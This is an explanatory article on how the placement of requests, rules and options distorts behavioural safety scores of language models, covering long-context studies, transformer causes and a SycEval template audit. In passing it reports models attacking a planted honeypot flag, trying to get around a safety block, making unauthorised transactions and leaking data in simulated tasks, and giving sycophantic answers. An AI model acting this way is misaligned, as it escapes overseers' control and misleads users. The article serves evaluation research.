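# Position and Order Effects in Behavioural Safety Evaluations of AI Models

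## What position effects are and how they distort a safety score

A position effect is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by moving one part of its input without changing anything else. For example, a model may refuse a request for malware at the end of a long document but comply when the same request is at the top. Safety testers have to choose where to put the harmful request, rule or temptation, so the score can reflect that choice as well as the model. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell how much each contributed.

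### Safety evaluations and their scores

The glossary of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines evaluation as an umbrella term for any systematic assessment of an AI system. A behavioural safety evaluation is a narrower kind, in which the evaluator gives the model a situation, treats the model as a black box and records what it does. It aims to measure propensity (what a model tends to do) rather than capability (what it can do), a distinction *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also makes. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a recent large example, covered 904 scenarios and 24 models. An AI system scored the responses, and its scoring was checked against human judges.

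A model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next output, including the system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), the user's messages, any documents, the results of tools such as a web search, and the model's own earlier turns. The context may be one sentence long in a simple chat test, but in an agent test, where the model works through a task by calling tools, it may include hundreds of tool results before the moment the evaluator cares about.

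A safety score is usually a share, such as the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a slightly wider measure, the harmless response rate. This is the share of harmful prompts that the model responded to without facilitating the harm, whether or not it refused outright. For whole conversations, Anthropic measures the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so one inappropriate response makes the whole conversation count as a failure.

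Agent tests more often count misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol model produced a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak, in 18.8% of simulated workplace tasks. The rate was 8.0% when the model's instructions included a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. That difference comes from adding the policy. A position effect would be a difference between two runs that both included the policy, one at the top of the instructions and one at the bottom. The rate alone does not show where the policy was placed.

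### Placement and the words that go with it

Placement is where an element of an evaluation appears in the context, defined by its turn, its role (system, user or tool) and its position within the text. For example, "Never delete files" has a different placement as the first line of a system prompt than as the last line of the user's fifth message. A position effect is called an order effect when the elements being moved are of the same kind, such as answer options.

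The terms "primacy" and "recency" come from the psychology of memory. As *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) recounts, people recall the beginning and the end of a list better than the rest. For language models, primacy means that what comes first has more influence. In the tests of *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 favoured earlier items throughout, though the strength of the preference varied more than fivefold between test conditions. Recency means that what comes last has more influence, as when a model obeys the later of two conflicting rules only because it is later.

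"Lost in the middle" describes models' weaker use of material in the middle of a long context than at either end. The phrase comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu, Lin and colleagues had models answer questions from several documents and look up values in long lists. Performance was often highest when the relevant item came first or last. A model might similarly overlook a safety warning on page 40 of an 80-page file. Newer models vary a great deal. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), one model was near-perfect on tasks at the end of a long input but got 8% right in the middle, while another showed no drop under the same conditions.

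A honeypot is an opportunity to misbehave that the evaluator plants in a test to see whether the model takes it. OpenAI built one from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which the model must capture a hidden "flag". OpenAI hid a second flag in the infrastructure around the test, which a well-aligned model should leave alone. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges, so the zero is limited evidence about other tasks. Placement also matters because a honeypot that no model finds will yield a zero too. OpenAI checked for this in a separate test with a planted message board, which both models found in at least 97.5% of runs.

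A judge is a language model that grades or compares the behaviour of other models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a judge flagged a small share of runs as research sabotage, but human reviewers found that every flag was a false alarm. The material a judge reads also has a position in the judge's own context. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists position bias among the known faults of judges, meaning that a judge's verdict on two answers can change when their order is swapped.

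### A ranking that depends on placement

Suppose an evaluator hides harmful requests in long documents and measures how often two models refuse them. The models and figures are invented. "pp" means percentage points.

| Refusal rate (invented) | Request at the start | Request at the end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Model B | 78% | 80% | 79% |
| Leader | B by 18 pp | A by 10 pp | B by 4 pp |

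An evaluator who tests only at the end will report that A is safer, while one who tests only at the start will report that B is safer, and by a wider margin. They disagree because A's result changes by 30 percentage points between the two placements and B's hardly changes. That 30-point change is larger than the gap between the models at either placement.

The average doesn't show which model is safer either, because it assumes that half of all harmful requests come at each end of the document. If a share *p* of them comes at the end, A refuses 60 + 30*p* per cent and B refuses 78 + 2*p* per cent. These rates are equal when *p* is 18/28, or about 0.64, so A is safer when more than roughly 64% of harmful requests come at the end, and B is safer when fewer do.

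### Three ways placement harms a result

Placement can act as a confound, as an undeclared condition or as noise.

A **confound**, in the strict sense, is a feature that varies together with the thing under comparison, so that the measured difference reflects both. Suppose A's developer tests at the end of the document and B's developer tests at the start. The published figures are 90% and 78%, so A appears to lead by 12 percentage points, a gap that exists at neither placement. Position can also confound a test of a single model. An evaluator who wants to know whether long inputs weaken refusals may compare a bare request with one that follows fifty pages of filler (text with no bearing on the task). This lengthens the input but also moves the request from the beginning to the end. Evaluators can avoid the confound by giving each arm (each version of the evaluation) the same placements,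 or by counterbalancing placements so that every element appears equally often at each.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides a subtler case. Its benchmark has 1,543 harmful instructions, each with a related document of about 5,400 words on average. The researchers ran every case twice, with the instruction before the document and after it, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. This rule is reasonable, because a secure model should respond safely wherever the instruction stands. But they then compared this rate with the rate for the instruction alone, where the model had only one chance to fail. The safety rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 73.7% with the instruction alone to 40.4% with the document.

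Some of that fall may come from the counting rule. If GPT-4o's unsafe responses at the two placements never fell on the same case, its average safety rate across the placements would be 70.2%; if they always did, it would be 40.4%. The two headline rates are therefore consistent with the document having lowered GPT-4o's average safety rate by anywhere from 3.5 to 33.3 pp. For Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 74.2% to 13.4%, the same arithmetic gives a loss of at least 17.5 pp, so long contexts made it less safe even if its unsafe responses never fell on the same case.

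**Undeclared condition.** Here every model gets the same placement, so the comparison is fair for that placement. It becomes misleading when the evaluator reports "A is safer" and leaves out "when the request comes last". The effect of placement cancels out only if it is the same for every model, and there is evidence that it isn't. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that some older models gave fewer harmful responses when the harmful content was in the middle of the input than when it was at the beginning, while others gave more.

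Fixed placements are common for sensible practical reasons. In one of OpenAI's tests, every run begins immediately after a second model has blocked an action as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both models had just read the prohibition, so the test doesn't measure how either would treat one from two hundred steps earlier. OpenAI at least states the starting point, so a reader can see this limit.

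Other fixed placements are easier to miss. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) built 679 four-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In the original order, the correct answer came first in every question, so a model that tends to pick the first option gains marks without knowing the answers. Parupudi noticed this and also included shuffled orders.

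The same study gives some idea of how much an unreported setting can change a ranking. Parupudi tested 12 models under 26 defensible set-ups that differed in option order, prompt format and scoring method, and four of the models came first under at least one set-up. That count slightly overstates the instability, because two of the four came first in 24 of the set-ups, mostly by wide margins. The other two each led once, by one question and by three questions out of 3,679. The benchmarks also mainly tested capability, and the scoring method had a larger effect than the option order. The study is therefore good evidence that the set-up can change which model comes first, but rather weaker evidence that position alone will.

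Rankings by safety score can reverse too. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67%, behind Claude Opus 5 at 96.34%. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic supplies a system prompt, Fable 5.1 led by 99.53% to 98.54%. The surrounding instructions changed, not the placement of the request, but the pattern is the same as in the invented table. Anthropic was right to publish both sets of results.

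Reporting standards have not quite caught up with placement. Ulurmak and Kurban name six things that a safety protocol must specify before anyone can interpret its score:

- which behaviours count as harmful
- what access the attacker has
- how many attempts the attacker gets, and when they stop
- how the judge scores responses
- what the defence costs in usefulness and needless refusals
- the model version, system prompt, decoding settings and tool permissions

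The survey has no separate entry for placement. In discussing benchmarks generally, it recommends reporting the exact prompt template and the policy on item order, and labelling a ranking as protocol-sensitive if it reverses under reasonable protocol choices. An exact template would reveal most placements in a one-message test, but much less about a long agent run, where the model's own actions help determine the order in which things appear.

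Position effects add noise to a safety score when placement varies and nobody records it. A script may insert each request at a random point in a document without logging where, or an agent may meet a honeypot early in one run and late in the next. For model A, a batch in which 70% of requests happened to fall at the end would give a refusal rate of 81%, and a batch with 30% at the end would give 69%, a difference of 12 pp with no change in the model. More runs will make the figure more stable, but it will still be an average over a mix of positions that the evaluator didn't choose and can't describe.

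An evaluator who records the order of the answer options can separate the effect of that order from the model's own randomness. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports an attempt to do this with a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to cyberattacks. The model changed its answer on 9.2% of questions across four identical calls and on 37.4% across four rotations of the options, which leaves 28.2 percentage points for the order of the options. If the testers had shuffled the options without recording the order, the whole 37.4% would have looked like the model's own randomness.

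### When the effect is real behaviour

Position effects are part of how a model behaves, so evaluators should not average them away as artefacts. If model A complies more often with requests at the top of a document, people can get harmful help from it by putting their requests there, and a safety evaluation should detect this. Evaluators make a mistake when they leave the effect unmeasured or attribute it to something else, such as better training or the length of the input.

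The relevant figure depends on how the model will be used. If a product always puts the user's question after the uploaded file, the "end" column applies, and choosing A is defensible for requests that users type themselves. That column isn't enough to judge the risk from harmful instructions inside the file, because whoever wrote the file chose where to put them.

Someone who can try both placements needs only one of them to work, so the useful measure against that person is the share of requests the model refuses at both, which is the LongSafety rule. The invented table doesn't give this share exactly, but it must be between 50% and 60% for model A and between 58% and 78% for model B. Model B is very probably safer by this measure, but the ranges overlap by 2 percentage points, and only a record of what each model did with each request at each placement would settle which is safer.

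## How strongly current models depend on position, and why

The size of position effects already differed greatly between models in 2023. That year, Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo 2,655 questions, each with 20 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The model got 75.8% right when that passage came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it came tenth, which was slightly worse than the 56.1% it got with no passages at all. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 stayed between 55.9% and 60.1% at all five positions tested.

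Those models are obsolete, and the best current ones get almost everything right on many tests that only require finding a fact hidden in a long text. Position effects remain in harder tasks. Among models released in 2026, moving a task to the middle of a long input can leave the score almost unchanged or lower it by about 50 percentage points. Both results can occur in the same model, depending on the text around the task.

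### A task in the middle of a long input

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Context Rot Evaluation, a test that *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* introduced in May 2026. The researchers placed individual school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark in filler text, either in the middle or at the end, just before the model's answer. The filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or unrelated news and Wikipedia text. Inputs were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and each combination of position, filler and length used 50 problems.

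The nine models came from five Chinese developers. This table shows how much accuracy changed at 64,000 tokens when the problem moved from the end to the middle. The four newer releases have no results for unrelated text.

| Change from end to middle (pp) | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
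| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −32 | −54 | no data |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | +2 | −50 | no data |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −4 | −18 | no data |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −34 | no data |

When the filler was worked solutions, three of the four newer releases stayed within 6 percentage points of their accuracy at the end. When it was unanswered problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points across the three lengths. With this second filler, the newer GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi models did about as badly as the older ones. Only MiMo clearly improved, but that comparison is between a "Flash" model and a "Pro" one, so the gain may have little to do with the release date.

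Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. With 50 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 pp either way, and most of the 64,000-token results come from a single random draw of the test material. With the test problem in the middle of unanswered problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 76% right on one draw and 90% on another. This variation is far too small to explain the losses of 80 or 90 pp.

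Longer inputs didn't always lead to larger losses. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12, 24 and then 88 percentage points as the worked solutions grew longer, but among unanswered problems it lost 76 points at 8,000 tokens, 20 at 32,000 and 94 at 64,000. An evaluator who tested only the middle length would have missed most of the loss.

The type of filler mattered at least as much as its length. When the filler was unrelated text, four of the five older models stayed within 4 pp at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and three of those four also did so at 64,000. The fifth, Qwen, lost about 30 pp at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. For most of these models, distance from the end did little harm unless the filler contained something the model could mistake for its task.

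The wrong answers support the same conclusion. Among the five older models, 76% of errors on problems placed in the middle matched the correct answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% at the end. The researchers attribute most of the 22% to coincidence, since many answers are small whole numbers. At 8,000 tokens, when the problem was in the middle of worked solutions, every wrong answer Qwen gave was the answer to the last filler problem, apparently because it copied the solution nearest to the end. In the same condition, 82% of MiMo-v2-Flash's errors matched the answer to some filler problem but only 23% matched the answer to the last one, so the models didn't all fail in the same way.

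When the test places a problem among other unanswered problems, the last thing the model reads before replying is a different question. The researchers acknowledge that the "positional sensitivity" they measured may partly be confusion about which question to answer. They found that accuracy was lower in the middle than at the end, but they never placed the problem at the start, so we don't know whether accuracy recovers there, as it did for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

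To check that the models could still solve the problems, the researchers added a second copy of each problem at the end, at 8,000 tokens and with the filler that had hurt each model most. All nine models came within 4 percentage points of their accuracy with a single copy at the end, and Qwen rose from 4% to 94%. A second copy in the middle left Qwen at 4% but raised Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92%. At 64,000 tokens, the second copy at the end returned two of the four models tested to their usual level and left the other two 10 and 12 percentage points short.

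The probe shows that the models could still solve the problems. It doesn't explain why they failed when the problems were in the middle, because adding a copy at the end makes the problem more recent, more frequent and more conspicuous at once. Kimi recovered even though both copies were still far from the end, so repetition may have helped it pick out the right question.

A smaller test with ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, gave weaker support. All nine models scored 6 to 40 percentage points lower with the question in the middle at 8,000 tokens, but only Qwen's drop was clearly more than chance. The test also showed that filler can lower a score even when the question is at the end, the best placement. Three older models scored 28 to 46 points lower when unanswered problems came before the question than when it appeared alone.

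### What benchmarks and developers report

The same researchers examined 11 long-context benchmarks to see whether they would reveal these failures. Only two, Needle-in-a-Haystack and RULER, make position a main variable, and both mostly test whether a model can find information. Two synthetic reasoning benchmarks vary position as a secondary variable, and one benchmark mixes both approaches. The other six neither control nor report the position of the relevant material.

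They also checked the official documents for the four newer models, as of 10 May 2026, for results from seven families of long-context benchmarks. None of the 28 possible results appeared in a main results table, while coding and agent benchmarks filled 20 of 28 places in the same tables. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.1, did report Needle-in-a-Haystack and RULER results, but only for a small stand-in model that it used to justify a design choice. The count of zero slightly overstates the gap, because LongBench, one of the seven families, doesn't control position. Still, a buyer comparing these models could not have learned from the main tables that GLM-5.1 loses half its accuracy in one of these conditions.

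There appear to be no published results of this kind for the flagship models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Context Rot Evaluation included no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The newer models in the table differ so much from one another that they are a poor guide to how a GPT or Claude model would do, so evaluators who need to know will have to test those models directly.

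### Whether larger and newer models are less sensitive

In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested how the position of solved examples in a prompt affects a model's answers. They ran ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, placing the same block of five examples at the start or end of the system prompt, or at the start or end of the user's message. On average, the models did best with the examples at the start of the system prompt. Placing the examples at the end of the user's message, after the question, worked worst and changed the most answers.

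Moving the examples in a prompt generally changed larger models' answers less. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of answers from Llama 3 3B and fewer than 10% from Llama 3 70B. One exception was GSM8K, where Llama 3 70B did much better with the examples after the question, and the share of answers that improved rose from 21.5% to 88%. Cobbina and Zhou conclude that the best placement depends on both the task and the model.

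Another reason to be careful with this trend is that the larger models also gained less from having examples at all on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Moving examples that a model hardly needs can't change much, so the result doesn't show that a large model would be equally steady if someone moved a rule or fact it did need.

In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (2026), Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths reported that newer models had stronger positional biases than their predecessors, which looks like the opposite trend. They studied judgements based on several pieces of evidence whose order should not matter. People may favour early or late evidence depending on whether they update their view as the evidence arrives or only at the end. The models did not follow this pattern.

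These two findings don't really conflict, because Cobbina and Zhou compared small models with large ones, while Cekinmez and colleagues compared old models with new ones, and a newer model need not be larger. The tasks also differ. Worked examples help a model towards an answer that is usually right or wrong wherever the examples are placed, whereas a judgement about mixed evidence can go either way. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) makes a related distinction between favouring certain places in the input, whatever they contain, and favouring an option because of its order among the choices. A model could easily improve on one and get worse on the other. So when a safety evaluation uses a model as a judge, the model's good retrieval from long files is weak evidence of whether its verdicts depend on order.

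The evidence on model size is harder to reconcile. Liu and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, favoured only the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions favoured both ends. Primacy thus appeared in the larger models, but it weakened with size in the worked-example study. The difference may come from the task, since Liu and colleagues moved the fact that answered the question and the other study moved examples. Neither result supports a general rule that larger models can safely be tested at only one position.

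Studies in the wider literature disagree partly because they filled different shares of the context window, the largest input a model can accept. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and measured each input as a share of the window. Accuracy for information in the middle of the input was furthest below accuracy for both ends when the input filled no more than half the window. With longer inputs, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, and the models did better the closer the information was to the end.

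This explains why some teams found a dip in the middle and others, using inputs of about 100,000 tokens, did not. The same file can also produce different patterns in two models just because their context windows differ. Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning question with a simpler question about a fact needed to answer it. When a model got the simpler question right, its reasoning accuracy depended much less on position, so most of the effect seems to come from failing to find the fact.

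### How the architecture favours the two ends

Researchers have proposed causes in the models' design and in their training. The design argument starts with the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which processes text in layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token by mixing in information from other tokens. In most language models, a token can use only itself and earlier tokens, a restriction known as causal masking.

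A toy case with four tokens shows why this favours the beginning. Suppose each token's output in every layer is an equal average of itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token makes up all of the first output, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. In the second layer, the fourth token averages these four outputs, which raises the first token's share of it from 25% to about 52%.

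| Share of influence on the fourth token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The last row adds residual connections, which carry a token's existing content past each layer and add it to the result. Here each layer keeps half of the old content and takes half from the average. The fourth token now has a direct route to the output, so its share rises to 39%. The two middle tokens have the least influence, which produces the familiar U-shape before any training.

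Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the first half of this argument in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. They showed that in a causally masked attention network without residual connections, influence converges on the first token as the number of layers grows. This predicts primacy but not the recovery at the end. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, added residual connections and derived the full curve for a network with random weights. Without those connections, the influence of a point a fraction *x* of the way through a long input, after *H* layers, is proportional to (ln 1/*x*)^(*H*−1). This grows without limit towards the start and falls to zero at the end. Residual connections add a spike at the last token.

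Chowdhury checked the prediction on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network by measuring how strongly the final output responded to small changes at each position. The ranking of positions matched the theory with a correlation of 0.99. The broad U-shape remained after normal training, along with sharp local peaks at the boundaries between documents.

This curve is weak evidence about when a model will answer wrongly, because Chowdhury measures influence and does not claim that it equals accuracy. The spike at the end also covers only one token, which in a chat is usually formatting, while evaluators care about whole passages. Chowdhury suggests that training spreads the spike backwards over nearby text, which would explain why models use the last document well, but the proof doesn't cover that step.

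In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) prove that masking can amplify the start and that residual connections can preserve an advantage at the end. Neither alone guarantees a U-shape, which follows in trained networks only under further conditions on what the network has learned. This is compatible with Chowdhury's result, which applies to random weights, but Huan and Yuan's result better fits the flat or one-sided patterns in real models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) compares a theoretical model of masking, residual connections and position encoding with the measured influence of tokens across 30 combinations of model and dataset. The theoretical model came close to the measurements, with about 85% less error than two simpler versions.

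Because of masking, the tokens of a document can't take into account a question that comes after it. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo's long-context version to look up a value in a list of 300 pairs, and it got 45.6% right when the pair was in the worst position. When the question came both before and after the list, it got everything right. Repeating the question barely helped when the model had to answer from several documents, so masking can explain only part of the position effect there.

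Another proposed cause is position encodings, which give the network information about where tokens are. A common type, RoPE (rotary position encoding), rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position, so how well two tokens match depends partly on how far apart they are. Wu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, attention within one layer falls as this distance grows, which favours nearby text.

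Over many layers, this preference for nearby text competes with masking's bias towards the start. For a simpler encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty *m* for each token of distance, influence peaks about *t*/(e^*m* − 1) tokens before the end after *t* layers. With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.1, that is about 228 tokens. Doubling the layers doubles this distance, and a stronger penalty shortens it. Influence has a single peak, so these two effects alone don't produce a U-shape.

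Researchers disagree about how much RoPE matters. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) treats RoPE's weakening of distant text as the problem to fix. Chowdhury found that removing RoPE from an untrained network left the curve almost unchanged. This is expected with random weights, because rotating random vectors makes no difference on average. The result doesn't rule out a larger role for RoPE once training has given the vectors meaning.

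### What training adds

Training data can create the U-shaped bias towards the first and last items. Wu and colleagues trained tiny attention networks from scratch to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be at any position in the training data, the networks favoured early items, and networks with more layers had a stronger bias. The U-shape appeared only when the match in the training data was always first or last, and only in networks with a position encoding.

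Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on memory tasks from psychology, using lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list began at its start, and models that had to recall only the last few items favoured the end. When trained on both tasks, the GPT-2 models showed a U-shaped pattern, recalling items at the start and end of the list better than those in the middle. Llama still recalled nearly everything, although it tended to begin at one end or the other.

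The team then disrupted attention sinks, which are early tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their content. Recall of the whole list got worse and the advantage of the first items disappeared, while recall of the last few items hardly changed. A T5 model, which can read input in both directions, showed no primacy on the same task. This is good evidence that primacy needs both left-to-right processing and a task that requires remembering distant material.

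Extending this explanation to commercial models is conjecture. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining also mixes long-range and short-range recall, but nobody has shown that the mixture in real training data produces the curves seen in real models. Instruction tuning is probably not the main source, because Liu and colleagues found the same U-shape in one model before and after it, though the gap between positions was smaller afterwards.

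Causal masking probably doesn't fully explain position effects. *Beyond Semantics* compared transformers with state-space models, which process a sequence without attention, and found retrieval weakest for material in the middle of the prompt.

Training can reduce the effect, whatever its origin. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) describes a training method that removed the dip in accuracy in the middle for an older model, Vicuna-7B, raising accuracy there by up to 18 points. The method improved accuracy at the worst position in all 12 comparisons across six models. In one set-up the dip disappeared but accuracy rose towards the end, so it still depended on position. A developer could use such a method without changing the architecture, which is another reason not to infer a model's position effects from its design.

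None of these theories explains the largest losses in Context Rot Evaluation. If influence depended only on position, performance would drop in the middle of the context whatever the filler. But MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 percentage points when the filler was worked solutions and nothing when it was news and Wikipedia text of the same length. A plausible explanation is that text in the middle influences the output less, but that this matters little until similar text closer to the end competes with it. The experiment can't confirm this. Whatever the mechanism, padding a harmful request with other requests is a different test from padding it with news articles, even when the request is in the same position.

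## Listing everything in an evaluation that has a position

Evaluators can't control a placement they haven't noticed, so the first step is to list every element of the context and its position. The list should come from the exact text the model receives, because software often adds, moves or drops material after the evaluator has written the prompt.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, describes how easily this goes wrong. One test ran BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social bias, through three frameworks that developers use to build AI agents. The code that loaded the questions left out the answer options, so the four models never saw "unknown", the unbiased choice for the many BBQ questions that give too little information for an answer. None of the models ever chose it, which looked like a dramatic increase in bias. Gringras found the error only by reading the prompts.

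### Printing the context and marking each element

The procedure is the same for any evaluation:

1. Run a test item through every arm, with the same software as in the real evaluation.
2. Save the complete input to every model call. For a model on the evaluator's own machine, this is the final text after the chat template (the code that joins the messages together) has run. For a commercial service, it is the request that the evaluator's software sends, and the provider may add text that nobody outside can see.
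3. Mark each element, and record its turn, its role, its place within the text and its distance from the model's answer.
4. Put the arms side by side and look for differences other than the one under test.

Distance means the number of tokens between the end of the element and the start of the output that the evaluator grades. It includes any reasoning the model writes first, so a rule placed just before the reply may be thousands of tokens from the final answer. Total input length is also worth recording, since Veseli and colleagues found that position effects changed with the share of the context window in use.

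In a chat test, it is usually enough to record the positions for a few items per arm, because every item goes through the same template. Agent tests need a record for every run, because the model's own actions affect where things appear.

| Element | What to record | What evaluators can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task or harmful request | Start, middle or end of its message, and what follows it | Filler moves the request as well as lengthening the input |
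| Rules | System prompt or user message, first or last, any repeats | A summary of the conversation may move or drop them |
| Format instruction | With the question or in a later message | Shared formatting code may add it in only some arms |
| Hint or honeypot | The step at which the model first sees it, before or after the relevant rule | The step may differ from run to run |
| Tool list | Before or after the rules, and the order of the tools | Software inserts it, so it may not be in the template |
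| Documents | Their order, and whether they precede the question | Search software may reorder them for each item |
| Answer options | Their order, and whether every model call includes them | The safe answer may always have the same letter |
| Earlier test items | How many come first, and which | Items that share a conversation can affect each other |
| Judge input | The order of the grading rules, transcripts and answers | The judge has its own context, which needs its own printout |

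The format instruction is probably the easiest to overlook, because evaluators usually add it only so that a script can read the answer.

### The SycEval audit

SycEval, a benchmark published by Fanous and colleagues in 2025, measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. The user objects either in the first message or after the model has answered. The objections have four strengths, each adding to the one before: a bare objection, a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. On maths questions, the sycophancy rate was 61.75% when the objection came before the answer and 56.52% when it came after. Fanous and colleagues attributed this gap to timing. They found no significant gap on medical questions.

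In September 2026, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, showed that the two templates differ in more than timing. The mismatch is easy to see in a list of placements for the weakest objection, here in the audit's multiple-choice version:

| Element | Objection after the answer | Objection before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | Turn 1, user | Turn 1, user |
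| Model's first answer | Turn 2, model | Absent |
| Statement that the model is wrong | Turn 3, user, at the start | Absent |
| Target answer that the user suggests | Absent | Turn 1, user, after the question |
| Format instruction | Turn 3, user, at the end | Turn 1, user, at the end |

Only the early objection includes a target answer, so the gap could come from when the user objects or from whether the user suggests an alternative. The same mismatch exists at the second strength, which adds only a claim of expertise. At the two highest strengths, both templates include a target answer.

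The audit follows a general method that works for any comparison between templates:

- Name the variable under test, which here is timing.
- Find any feature of the template that changes along with it, which here is the naming of a target.
- Build the missing arm, so that each can change while the other stays fixed.

In the missing arm, the user would object after the model's answer and suggest a target. Comparing this arm with SycEval's late objection, which names no target, would show the effect of naming one. Comparing it with the early objection, which does name a target, would show the effect of timing. An early objection has to name a target because the model hasn't yet given an answer to object to, so nobody can check whether timing would have the same effect when the user names no target.

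Gupta and colleagues measured the follow rate, the share of responses whose final answer matched the target. They sampled 20 responses per question in each arm.

| Change in follow rate (pp) | SycEval's comparison | Naming alone | Timing, with naming fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +34.4 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
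| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

SycEval's comparison is the sum of the other two columns, apart from rounding. It is positive in every row, so an early objection seems to make models more sycophantic. With naming held fixed, however, the timing effect reversed in three of the five model conditions. Two of those three used Llama-3.1-8B, so the reversal occurred in two of the three models. Qwen3-4B kept the original direction on multiple choice, and a complete rerun gave nearly the same result (+21.0 pp).

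The free-form tests, which used SycEval's own questions and grading procedure, give the best evidence that naming a target matters. At the two lowest strengths, where SycEval leaves the target out, adding one to the late objection raised Llama's follow rate by 49.5 pp (weakest) and 47.5 pp (next weakest). At the two highest strengths, where SycEval already includes a target, the rises were 5.9 and 4.3 pp, and neither was significant.

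Part of the naming effect comes from the measure itself. If the user suggests nothing, a model can match the target only by coincidence, and switching to some other wrong answer doesn't count as following. The follow rate also combines giving up right answers with accepting valid corrections. *FIGS* (2026) makes a similar criticism of SycEval's overall sycophancy rate. The multiple-choice results look rather different for questions that the model first answered correctly:

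| Wrong final answers | Late objection, no target | Late objection, target | Early objection, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5% | 43.5% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 59.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

Naming a target still at least doubled the error rate for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama, and early objections still did less harm than late ones that named a target. But naming did no harm to Qwen3-4B, whose naming effect came from accepting the right answer when the user suggested it. For Llama, even SycEval's original comparison is now reversed, with rates of 22.7% for early objections and 29.3% for late ones. Early objections had looked worse for Llama only because the pooled rate included corrections.

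Even with naming fixed, the early and late conditions differ in more than timing. In the free-form version, the user presents the early objection as a claim they have seen somewhere and the late one as their own opinion. The format instruction also moves from before the question to the end of the conversation.

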